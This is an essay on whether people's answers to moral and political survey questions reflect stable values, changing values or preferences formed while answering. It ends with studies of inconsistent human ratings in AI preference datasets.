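In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged each person's answers to many questions in the same broad area of policy. The averages were more stable over time than the single answers, and averages of more questions were more stable. The researchers concluded that most people have stable political preferences, which error in the individual questions had hidden.

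### What averaging can recover

A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910 gives the benefit to expect from averaging. If one answer has reliability r, the average of k answers has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With a single-answer reliability of 0.66 and five answers, the reliability of their average is 3.3/3.64, or about 0.91. With ten answers it is 0.95. The true score is the same in all five answers, so its contribution to the variation stays at 0.66 after averaging. The errors differ between answers and partly cancel, so their contribution falls to a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.068. Dividing 0.66 by the new total of 0.728 gives 0.91.

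Averaging works only if the errors are independent. Suppose half the error in the dilemma ratings comes from the person's mood, and she gives all five answers in one sitting. Her mood pushes them all the same way, so averaging does not reduce that half. The reliability of the average is then only 0.76, and a thousand answers in the same sitting would not raise it above 0.80. This may have happened to some extent in the study by Helzer and colleagues, where people's averages over five dilemmas still correlated at only 0.66 from one occasion to the next. But those were yes-or-no answers, which carry less information than ratings, so mood need not be the reason.

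The formula also assumes that the true score stays fixed. If a man gives the surgeon's act a 2 for five weeks and a 6 for the next five, his average is 4, which never matched his view.

An average of a person's answers to different questions measures only what the questions have in common, as with the sacrificial dilemmas. For example, her average over many questions about taxes, welfare and housing may show a steady leaning on economic policy without showing that she has a definite opinion about housing.

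Greater stability after averaging repeated answers to a single question also doesn't show that everyone has a stable opinion, only that many people do. Suppose Converse's division is exactly right. On some issue, 66% of people always give the same answer, half of them yes and half no, and the other 34% toss a coin every time. Two rounds of answers will correlate at 0.66. If everyone answers five times in each round, the averages will correlate at 0.91, as the formula predicts, because averaging cancels coin tosses as well as it cancels errors around a real opinion. So Converse could expect greater stability after averaging, as Achen would.

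### Noise in the question or in the person

If vague questions cause the instability, better questions should reduce it. Jenke and King tested this with four questions from the 2008 American National Election Study, a large academic survey. They randomly gave people either the original wording or an improved one. Reversals rose slightly for two questions and fell by somewhat more for the other two, but none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

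They also ran dozens of surveys in which people answered the same two-option question twice in one session, with other questions in between. Most of these questions asked people to choose between two political candidates described by lists of characteristics, much as the kidney surveys described patients. On average, 23% of people gave a different answer the second time. Because the two answers came so close together, a change of values seems very unlikely to explain most of the reversals. Jenke and King estimate that 11% to 33% of people in a 1948 survey changed the vote they reported between interviews a month apart.

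They conclude that much of the noise comes from people themselves and would remain even if the questions were perfect. They told respondents only that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice for the respondent and the country. The respondents then voted in four contests with the same odds. Someone who wants the best result should choose A every time, but 45% did not follow any such fixed rule. Across eight such experiments, the average share who did not was about half. Many people seem to match their choices to the odds, picking a candidate who is 70% likely to be better about 70% of the time. This gets them the better candidate only 58% of the time, while always picking the likelier one would get them the better candidate 70% of the time.

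These experiments are good evidence that people can vary their choices even when they know which option is better, but weaker evidence about people who contradict themselves without noticing. The respondents made their four choices together, so some may have spread their votes on purpose. The researchers also supplied the ranking, so the experiments cannot show that people already have one when they answer ordinary questions.

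It also seems too early to rule out the questions as a cause of unstable answers. When Jenke and King compared eleven common survey questions, almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53% changed their answer to a long question that asked them to place themselves between two views of environmental regulation. Answers were generally less stable on questions that took longer to answer, and Jenke and King advise researchers to write simpler ones. Some of this could support Achen's view. But the eleven questions differed in subject as well as wording, and the regulation question had seven possible answers, which makes a small shift easier.

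Carelessness accounts for part of the noise. People who spent about two seconds on a question reversed their answers as often as they would have by tossing a coin. The reversal rate fell as people took more time and levelled off at 22% after about ten seconds.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) complained that "measurement error" often makes up half or more of the variation in answers to attitude questions, although nobody could say what it consisted of. The work on haste and wandering attention begins to explain what causes this error. It does not show that a fixed value lies behind the error, because Jenke and King's model assumes a fixed preference from the start. Jenke and King accept that data like theirs cannot distinguish lasting dispositions from judgments that people form when asked.

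### The inner rational agent

The errors discussed so far are random, pushing a person's answers one way as often as the other. Other influences push consistently in one direction, and averaging does not remove them. In a 1990 experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug were willing to sell it for a median price of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money. Owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much. But this does not tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and we have no reason to think the true value lies halfway between them.

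Many behavioural economists treat effects like this as mistakes. They try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control, and treat that as her real preference. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a medical example similar to the kidney surveys. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about medical risks. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker had proposed estimating how far known biases distorted the answers, removing the distortion, and treating the patient according to the corrected preferences. They attribute the inconsistencies to defects in the survey as a measuring instrument. Achen's view of political surveys is similar, but in this case a patient's treatment depends on it.

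Infante and colleagues object that this method treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that no psychological theory describes such an agent. To explain why diners choose the cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter, we need only say that they notice it more and so give its attractions more weight. Calling one way of directing attention correct and the others mistaken adds nothing to the explanation. They ask whether the cake's position would still matter to a man who had a flawless memory, great intelligence and complete self-control but was otherwise like an ordinary diner. Perfect reasoning does not obviously tell him how much a small pleasure matters compared with his health.

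The same question arises about the woman and the kidney, if the order of the list swayed her. Better reasoning would stop her misreading the list, but she might still not know how many years of waiting are worth one year of life. In that case, her answer could depend on which item came first.

A psychologist can avoid this objection by treating the true score as only an average tendency. But an average tendency explains very little, and it is hard to see why a hospital should defer to it. If the psychologist says instead that the score measures a real value, Infante and colleagues can fairly ask for evidence that the value exists.

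They accept that people make mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices and the pricing is complicated, many customers fail to find the cheapest deal. It seems reasonable to call this an error, because the cheaper deal is better whatever the customer thinks. There is no such independent ranking of mugs and cakes, or of the answers to most moral questions.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can identify a mistake without imagining an inner agent. Suppose Joe cares a good deal about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. According to Hausman, these ordinary facts are enough to show that Joe would do better by his own standards to choose fruit over cake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Joe may regret the cake only when he is looking in the mirror. In the cafeteria,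 he may think that life has room for small pleasures, and he might regret being unable to buy the cake. An economist who calls the cake a mistake still has to explain why Joe's judgment at the mirror has more authority than his judgment in the cafeteria.

Hausman's reply works best when a person's regret is steady and she would express it in any setting. People probably regret many slips in this way. The reply is less convincing when a woman gives different answers on Monday and Thursday and stands by each on the day she gives it.

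Hausman later gave up much of this view. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), he argued that people typically form their preferences while choosing, so economists who claim to recover a hidden ranking are often inventing one. He kept an exception for choices based on false beliefs. When Gertrude drinks the wine in *Hamlet* without knowing it is poisoned, her choice is a mistake by her own preferences. On this later position, if the woman chose A because of a misprint in the expected years of life, correcting the misprint would show what she preferred. But if the order of the list swayed her, there may be no earlier preference to recover.

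## The view that values themselves change

Some people who reverse a moral answer made no mistake on either occasion. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church in Kansas, whose members picket military funerals and denounce gay people and Jews. Kumar and May recount in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress* that she left in 2012 after people she had befriended on Twitter questioned inconsistencies in her beliefs. She seems to have come to value different things, so it would be odd to treat her answers before and after as errors around one fixed score.

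On this view, some people who reverse their answers in surveys have changed in the same way, though less dramatically. The view cannot explain most reversals, because most do not last. But it offers a natural explanation of those that do, if other kinds of lasting change can be ruled out.

### Three changes that look alike

Suppose the woman in the kidney survey switches from A to B on Thursday and keeps choosing B for years. In the invented numbers from earlier, A's ten extra years of life are worth 1.20 to her (0.12 per year), and B's five extra years of waiting are worth 0.35.

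She may have a new factual belief. On Wednesday she reads that when doctors forecast a ten-year gap between patients, the actual gap is usually about two years. A year of life is still worth 0.12 to her, but A's advantage is now only 0.24, so she chooses B.

She may instead have applied an old value to a new case. She has always thought that people should wait their turn, but had never thought of the transplant list as a queue. Once she does, each year of waiting is worth 0.30 to her, so B's five years are worth 1.50.

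Or she may have a new weighting, which is the only one of these cases that is a moral change. She believes the forecasts and always knew that the list was a queue, but she now thinks a longer life matters much less than she used to. A year of life is now worth 0.024 to her, which again makes A's advantage 0.24.

We cannot tell from her choices alone which of these happened. If she divides every forecast gap by five, she will make the same choice between any two patients as if she had divided the weight of a year by five. Similarly, someone who had just started to care about taking turns would choose like the woman who had only just noticed the queue. An interviewer could learn more by telling her that the forecasts for these two patients are accurate. She should go back to A if her beliefs had changed, and stay with B if her weighting had. In the case of the queue, it would help to ask what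 she has long thought about queues for housing.

Keswani and colleagues had this problem with their own participants. Even with several sessions of choices from each person, they found it hard to work out how any individual had changed, because they had no information about why. They call this a fundamental limitation of learning preferences from choices.

The distinction also matters outside surveys. Kumar and May give the example of someone who turns against the death penalty after learning that false convictions are far more common than she had imagined. She has corrected an assumption, but her values may be the same. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, accepted more regulation of markets after the crash of 2008, but introduced his new position with "As much as I would prefer it otherwise". Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral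 Belief Revision*, take this as a sign that he had changed his economic beliefs but not his moral attitudes.

### Can arguments change what people value?

Horne and colleagues tested whether a single awkward case could shift people's agreement with a moral principle. Half the participants first judged the surgeon dilemma, in which almost everyone opposes the killing, while the other half judged different stories. Everyone then rated how far they agreed that in matters of life and death one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives", a principle most people strongly agree with. They answered on a slider without numbers, to make their answers hard to remember and repeat later.

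People who had considered the surgeon agreed with the principle less, by about 0.8 standard deviations. Six hours later, the gap was still about 0.6 standard deviations. In a second experiment, some participants rated the principle only in the evening, so they had no earlier rating to be consistent with. Those who had read about the surgeon that morning still agreed with it less. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the comparison group would have given the higher rating about 67% of the time.

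These results make a passing emotion an unlikely explanation. But six hours is a short time, and about two thirds of the participants in each experiment did not return for the evening session. It is also doubtful that anyone's values changed. As Horne and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, some people may not have had killing in mind when they read "whatever means necessary". The surgeon dilemma also produced the fewest reversals in the experiment by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong. The participants probably opposed such killings all along and realized that the principle they had endorsed was too broad for them to accept.

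Studies of meat eating can run longer, because researchers can check what people buy. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, divided students in four large philosophy classes at a Californian university into two groups. One group read an article arguing that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of farmed animals, and discussed it for fifty minutes. The other did the same with an article on giving to charity. Both groups could also watch a film on their topic. Beforehand, Cokelet and Singer expected the students who discussed meat to buy less of it, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

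Before the classes, 52% of both groups' larger food purchases (at least $4.99) contained meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45% for students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52% for the others. The researchers saw no sign of the effect fading over several weeks. Hardly anyone became vegetarian, so the drop came from many students eating somewhat less meat. In a questionnaire, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. But these opinions were only weakly related to what the students bought (a correlation of −0.13). Purchases made with vouchers for one campus restaurant showed no effect, although few students used the vouchers.

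The same researchers repeated the experiment in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). This time all 730 students discussed meat, and only half saw a film with footage from factory farms. Most of the seminar leaders ate meat, whereas those teaching the topic in the first experiment were all vegetarians. Meat's share of larger purchases fell from 51% to 42%, and hardly changed among 226 students from outside the classes. The share of students who called factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%, whether or not they saw the film. The evidence for a change in behaviour was weaker among those who had only read and talked. Meat's share of their larger purchases fell from 50% to 47%, which could easily be chance, though their meat purchases overall fell just enough to be statistically significant. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students, and the pandemic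 ended their plan to look for effects after a year or more.

A related experiment covers a longer period. *Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years* (2023) found that students who learned about meat's effect on the climate ate less meat, by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of a reversal in three years of records covering more than 100,000 meals.

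So teaching can change what people do for a long time, but that does not show that it changed their values. Someone who has just learned how much meat contributes to climate change has a new factual belief, which could last for three years as easily as a new value could. The article on farmed animals relies on the principle that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason. Most students presumably accepted that already, so they may have learned facts about farms or noticed for the first time that the principle applies to what they eat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues could not tell which part of the teaching worked. They add that students might also have responded to their emotions or to their classmates.

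Lasting effects of this size also seem to be unusual. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a meta-analysis of 41 randomised studies, found an average reduction of only 0.07 standard deviations. The exact figure is open to doubt, since Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, criticised the handling of missing data and the reasons for leaving out small studies. People also seem to rarely change their minds about moral dilemmas. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, had people decide a dilemma and then read reasons for their choice, against it, or both. Most kept their first decision whichever reasons they read.

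### Values a person cannot assess in advance

Deep changes in values may come from experience rather than argument. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise and change what she cares about most. Her main example is having a first child. Someone deciding whether to become a parent cannot work out what it will be worth to her, because she does not yet know what it is like. She also cannot simply rely on her current preferences, because having the child may replace them.

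Paul suggests that such a person should ask whether she wants to find out who she would become. Critics reply that she can learn a good deal from other parents, including how satisfied people like her tend to be. They seem right about satisfaction, but knowing how satisfied she is likely to be does not settle whether she should judge parenthood by the values she has now or by those she would acquire.

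Paul's account would also fit the nurse whose work on a dialysis ward led her to give more weight to waiting time. No one gave her an argument, but she may have come to care more about long waits as she learned what they are like. In such a case, it is hard to distinguish a new belief from a new value.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who set out to change their values. A student takes a classical music class because she suspects the music is worth loving, although it still bores her. She cannot fully explain why it is worth the effort, because only someone who already loved the music could do that. In Callard's account, the student's reason for taking the class is provisional, and she expects to replace it with a better one as she learns. Stigler and Becker would have said that her tastes stayed the same while her skill at listening grew, but the student regards her present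 lack of interest as a shortcoming.

If Callard is right, people sometimes have good reason to side with their later values before they hold them. But this depends on their aiming at the change, as the student did. It doesn't cover the nurse, who did not take the job to learn to care more about waiting, or someone taken in by a lobbyist, who did not aim at that change either.

### Choosing for a later self

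Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like the members of a committee. Each self assigns a value to every option, and the person should choose the option with the highest weighted total:

value of an option = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

Here u₁ is the option's value to one self and w₁ is that self's weight. Pettigrew does not think everyone must use the same weights. A person might give more weight to the selves most like her present one, or give some weight to a past self who made sacrifices for her.

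Suppose the woman has to recommend a policy for allocating kidneys. Her earlier self values a policy based on years of life at 10 and one based on waiting time at 4. Her later self values them at 3 and 8. With equal weights, years of life wins by 6.5 to 6. If the later self gets 60% of the weight, waiting time wins by 6.4 to 5.8. The result also depends on whether the two selves use the same scale. If the later self's values should be twice as large, waiting time wins even with equal weights, by 10 to 8. It is hard to see what could establish a common scale.

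In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist imagines someone who would prefer being single if she married, and would prefer being married if she stayed single. Suppose that if she married, she would rate marriage 4 and single life 6, and if she stayed single, she would rate single life 5 and marriage 7. According to Bykvist, her ratings of the life she isn't living are irrelevant to what is best for her. That leaves 4 for marriage and 5 for single life, so she should stay single.

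This is a sensible way to choose one's own life, but it doesn't carry over well to the kidney policy. The patients' claims do not depend on which policy would leave the woman more content with her opinions. Pettigrew's weights are also harder to defend in a moral case. People may owe something to the younger self who saved for their education, but it is hard to believe that Phelps-Roper owes her younger self a say in whether to picket funerals.

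### Which values should count?

One simple rule is to follow a person's latest values. A method that gives extra weight to their most recent choices partly follows this rule. The rule gives the answer most people would want for Phelps-Roper, but only because she left the church rather than joining it. It would also favour the woman's latest answer if a lobbyist's false stories had changed her values.

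This view also does badly when people adapt to deprivation. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster used the term adaptive preferences for wants that people shrink to fit what they can get, unintentionally and usually without noticing. For example, a man who has been on dialysis for nine years and has little hope of a transplant might once have wanted one badly, but now say that dialysis suits him and that long waits should not count for much. A hospital that went by his latest answer would give people like him less priority because they had already waited too long.

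Elster objected to only some of the ways people learn to want less. He thought the change could be a person's own if she trained herself on purpose, as the Stoics advised. He suggested that someone who adapts without noticing tends to disparage what she cannot have, while someone who plans the change tends to find more to like in what she has. This difference is a useful clue, but a survey that only asked the man to choose between patients would not reveal it.

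A rule that earlier values override later ones would protect the man on dialysis. A well-known case in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) supports this rule. A young Russian who will inherit large estates intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. Many people feel that she should keep the promise when he later changes his mind. But if the rule applied to everyone, it would also hold Phelps-Roper to the doctrines she grew up with.

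Giving earlier and later values equal weight is no better as a compromise. The church would keep half its influence over Phelps-Roper, and the lobbyist would get half of what he wanted. If values also gained weight with every year a person held them, the church's values would get more than half the weight, and values that came from a lie would eventually get more than half too if nobody exposed it.

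The remaining rule counts only changes that people make for reasons, and it handles these cases best. Phelps-Roper says that respect and friendliness made her willing to listen, but that she might never have changed her views without the arguments. The man on dialysis did not reach his new view by reasoning. The lobbyist's stories did give the woman reasons, but they were false, so the rule must also require that the reasons be true.

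Even then it seems too strict. It leaves out the nurse, whose experience on the ward many people would regard as moral learning of the best kind. It is also hard to apply because, as Kumar and May point out, people cannot easily tell by introspection whether reasoning, emotion or habit changed their outlook. A person who cannot give a reason may still have one. In some experiments, people condemned a taboo act that harmed nobody and could not say why, but other studies suggest they were responding to the risk of harm. A developer who relied on asking people for their reasons would accept some changes that were rationalised afterwards and reject some that were well founded.

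A wider rule could cover any change made in response to something relevant, such as true information, a good argument or close acquaintance with the people affected. But somebody would then have to decide what is relevant.

### Who decides what is legitimate?

Keswani and colleagues distinguish "legitimate" changes from other changes. Fatigue and inattention are easy cases for this distinction, because a tired person would usually disown her answer herself. In other cases, critics can object that people who call a change legitimate are only approving of its result.

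Suppose a young man from a secular family joins a church like Westboro after months of kind, patient conversation with its members, who point out real inconsistencies in his beliefs. His story is like Phelps-Roper's in reverse. Kumar and May present her change as moral progress, but few of their readers would say the same of his. If both changes came about in the same way, only their conclusions can explain why readers judge them differently. Similarly, a developer who thinks waiting should count might say the nurse had learned something, while one who cares only about years of life might say her sympathy for her own patients had biased her.

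A defender can reply that we can assess how a change came about without judging the result. We can ask whether the people who influenced her told the truth, whether she could hear the other side, and whether they would still have influenced her if she had noticed their influence. The philosopher John Christman proposed a test of this kind in 1991. Roughly, a value is a person's own if she did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. The woman would surely have resisted the lobbyist if she had known that he was lying, and we can see this without deciding which patient deserves the kidney.

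Anyone who gives this reply must accept the young man's conversion as legitimate if the church members dealt with him honestly and he remained free to question them. Some people will find that hard. But a judge who dislikes the church's views and still accepts the conversion is not using "legitimate" to mean "agrees with me".

The tests still favour some values over others. A church that teaches obedience and regards doubt as temptation will not agree that its members should hear the other side. This much bias seems tolerable, because people who disagree about how much waiting should count can still agree that lies should not settle the question.

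The case of the man on dialysis is a more serious difficulty. If someone explained to him that he had stopped wanting a transplant because he could not have one, he might be angry. Or he might say he was glad, because wanting one had made him miserable. In that case, Christman's test would accept his new preference, even though the hospital's long waiting list had produced it. It is also unclear how much his approval should count, since nine years of waiting may have changed the standards by which he judges the process.

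## The view that the preference is formed while answering

A person can misreport or give up a value only if she had it before anyone asked. The woman in the kidney survey may have had no preference between the two patients until she had to choose.

In May 1987 an interviewer asked an American teacher how much the government should spend on services. The teacher emphatically called for more spending, because the schools were in crisis. A month later the same teacher called for cuts, because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. Zaller and Feldman, the political scientists who report the case, argue that the teacher cared about schools and disliked big government throughout, and answered each time from whichever concern came to mind. They do not think the teacher made a mistake or changed views.

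### Answering from what comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman use the term "consideration" for a reason to favour one side of an issue. They assume that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. Someone answering a question averages over the considerations that come to mind at that moment. Which ones come to mind is partly a matter of chance, though people are more likely to think of something they have had in mind recently.

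Suppose the woman has many equally weighty considerations about the two kidney patients, and 80% of them favour A. If only one comes to mind, at random, she will choose A 80% of the time. If three come to mind, she will choose A whenever at least two of them favour A, which happens 90% of the time.

| Considerations that come to mind | Chance of choosing A | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
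| 1 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 90% | 19% |
| 5 | 94% | 11% |

Her answers fluctuate, but her tendency to favour A lasts as long as her considerations do. In separate surveys, Feldman and Zaller each found that people who know more about politics give steadier answers, which earlier research had not found. This view would also explain that result, because those people have more considerations they can easily recall.

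Zaller and Feldman tested the theory with a survey in which people answered three policy questions twice, a month apart. Half answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. The other half first said what the question brought to mind and then answered it. Between 36% and 48% of the first group showed some ambivalence, depending on the policy. In the second group, which had to think harder, about 75% did.

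In the first group, people whose remarks all favored the same side in both interviews gave the same answer twice about 90% of the time. People whose remarks were evenly split did so 50% to 59% of the time, although there were at most 11 such people for any policy. But conflicting remarks within a single interview hardly predicted a changed answer. The teacher, too, showed no sign of conflict on either occasion. Someone can apparently be undecided over a month without feeling undecided on any one day, so a survey that asked people how torn they felt would miss many such people.

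The theory also explains effects that random error cannot. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of respondents were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure rose to 73% when interviewers first asked whether Russia should let in American reporters. Random error would have pushed answers in both directions, but these moved in one, presumably because the earlier question made respondents think about fairness. Zaller and Feldman expected such effects mainly in ambivalent people, and a 1989 study by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues supports them. Earlier questions shifted answers by 19 percentage points on average among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and thought it important, but did not shift other people's answers.

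In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still defended the sampling model, but thought his 1992 book on public opinion had understated firm opinions that people may be unable to express in a survey. President Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would turn him out if South Vietnam fell to communism. Polls didn't show that voters cared that deeply, yet Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right. A survey question can fail to bring out a conviction, so wavering answers don't show that the person has none.

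### When the way of asking decides

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets like this one. The first bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants did this with every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by using real money and controlling for other explanations, but people still reversed their preferences.

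Random error does not easily explain this kind of preference reversal, because most of the reversals go in the same direction. The usual explanation is that people focus more on the $16 when they name a price, because a price is also an amount of money, and more on the odds when they choose.

Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic found a similar effect with a moral question in 1988. One road safety programme would reduce deaths in Israel to 500 a year and cost $55 million. Another would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. When people chose between the two, 67% preferred the programme that would save more lives. Other people saw the programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Only 4% gave numbers that implied a preference for saving more lives.

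Slovic drew these findings together in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). He argued that people often have no existing ranking to consult and build one with whatever method the question suggests. Tversky and Richard Thaler had compared this view to that of a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

The claim need not cover every preference. People surely know before anyone asks that they would rather win $16 than $4, or that fewer deaths are better. But they may not have a rate of exchange between deaths and money, or between years of life and years of waiting. Anyone who believes people do have such a rate has to say whether choosing or filling in numbers reveals it, and neither method is obviously more accurate.

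### Chater's stronger claim

Slovic's account leaves room for lasting values that people have trouble applying. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the cognitive scientist Nick Chater denies that people have hidden beliefs and motives. He begins by noting that readers can argue about why Anna Karenina threw herself under a train, but there is no fact about her motives beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks real people explain their own behavior in much the same way, by inventing a plausible story on the spot, with no inner record to check it against.

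He compares this to vision. People feel that they see a whole room in sharp colour, although at any moment their eyes pick out only a small patch in detail. Whenever they wonder about some detail, they look at it, so it seems to have been in view all along. Likewise, people find an opinion whenever they look for one, so they feel that they already held it.

Chater then has to explain why people are as consistent as they are. He says that each new thought draws on memories of earlier ones, so people follow their own precedents, much as judges do. But if a woman's memories reliably lead her to favour whoever would gain more years of life, those memories explain her judgments, which is much of what one could want from a value. Chater makes a good case that people cannot learn their motives by introspection, but his case that nothing lasting guides their answers is weaker, and his own account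 of precedents seems to count against it.

### Defending positions they had not taken

Experiments on choice blindness seem to show people inventing reasons for their choices. A researcher secretly swaps the option a person chose for one she rejected, then asks why she chose it. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first of these experiments, in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and were sometimes handed the other photograph. They missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

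Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the same idea to moral opinions. They asked 160 people walking in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Some people rated general principles and others rated controversies in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail to fight terrorism. When participants folded the first page over the back of the clipboard, a slip of paper stuck to the clipboard and uncovered reversed versions of two statements, while the ratings stayed the same. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should forbid the monitoring now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should permit it. The experimenter then asked participants to explain their answers.

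Participants noticed 41% of the reversals at once, and 47% in all, counting those they said afterwards had seemed wrong. Most participants (69%) accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the participants' original views judged that 53% had argued unequivocally for the opposite view at least once. An unnoticed reversal moved the rating by 4.4 points on average, so these were not weak opinions. People noticed more often when they had given a stronger rating, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of ratings at the two ends of the scale.

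Hall and colleagues hesitate to conclude that an opinion is not real if the person who holds it doesn't notice when it is reversed. That would mean about half of Swedes had no real opinion on the most visible moral issues of the day.

Poor memory and trust could produce the same result. The participants had filled in the form themselves minutes earlier and had little reason to expect its meaning to change. Even those who noticed a reversal almost never suspected the form, and assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Others may have thought that if they had marked an 8, they must have had a good reason. The experimenter also repeated the false position to them ("so you do agree that...?"), which made it a little awkward to object.

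*Self-delivered misinformation* shows that someone who misses a swap may still have had something to report. In this experiment, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it, and the researchers altered some of the answers before discussing them with the participants. A witness who accepts an altered answer has still seen the film, but she has trusted the form over her memory.

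I don't expect memory and trust to explain everything, though, because a participant can object to a statement she rejects without remembering her rating.

Hall and colleagues argue that if people had strong moral gut feelings on these issues, reading the opposite view aloud should have felt wrong. The results fit best with the view that people have reasons for both sides and use the ones that support whichever answer is recorded as theirs.

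That conclusion supports Zaller and Feldman's theory but weakens part of their evidence. In their survey, people's remarks matched their answers much better when made after answering (a correlation of about 0.70) than before (about 0.40). They attributed much of the difference to errors in coding the answers, but some respondents may have thought up reasons for the answer they had just given.

*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that earlier studies found people came to like a rejected option more after a researcher passed it off as their choice. So a preference that someone forms while answering may still guide her later.

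### Swapped choices between AI responses

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the method on the kind of task that developers use to train AI systems. He asked 50 people to pick the better AI response in each of 20 pairs. After half of the choices, he showed the chosen response alone on a new page and asked the participant to justify the choice. Four times per person, he showed the rejected response instead, under a heading that called it the participant's selection. Participants pointed out only 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

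One participant had picked a response explaining that people call Lucifer the morning star because of his link with the planet Venus. The next page showed a response claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The other justifications were more mixed. In 34.5% of the swaps, the participant's reasons matched the response she had originally chosen, and in 21% they matched the one on the screen. In another 35.5%, they were too vague to match either. Participants defended their real choice more often than the false one, which is odd if they had no preference to begin with. Language models did most of this sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain.

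The 9% also depends on a strict definition. A participant who criticised the response on the screen, but did not say that she had chosen the other one, counted as having missed the swap. The page did not show the other response, so she could not compare the two side by side. Wu found that 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, in their justifications or in a questionnaire at the end.

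More importantly, the swap came after the choice. Developers record the first click, and in ordinary training nobody swaps it. Wu did not show anyone the same pair twice, so he did not test whether a person would click the same way again. His experiment is good evidence that people's explanations are a poor check on their choices, but much weaker evidence that the choices are arbitrary.

### Sorting raters' answers

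Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) look directly at repeated ratings in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They divide answers into four kinds and apply these categories to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies out of 100.

| Kind of answer | What produced it | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The task required a score, and the person had no opinion | The same reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
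| Constructed preference | Whichever standard came to mind | The same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the question scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not fully formed | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

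These 44 cases cannot show how common each kind is among ratings in general, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only identical replies that one person had scored at least 15 points apart. This excluded steady answers, which are the most likely to express genuine preferences. The researchers also relied on the content of the reply to sort the cases. They called a case a non-attitude largely when they could not imagine what preference anyone might have about it, so unsurprisingly every greeting ended up in that group.

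To estimate how common inconsistency is, they counted pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. In their main results, these made up 20% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. In an appendix, they report 55% for PRISM at the same level of similarity, from a far larger pool of pairs, and do not reconcile the two figures.

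The PluriHarms figure has a different problem because nobody rated the same request twice. The researchers instead compared seven pairs of similar requests, and judged that in four of the pairs one request was more harmful than the other. Their breakdown implies that about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" came from people who agreed with the researchers about which request was more harmful.

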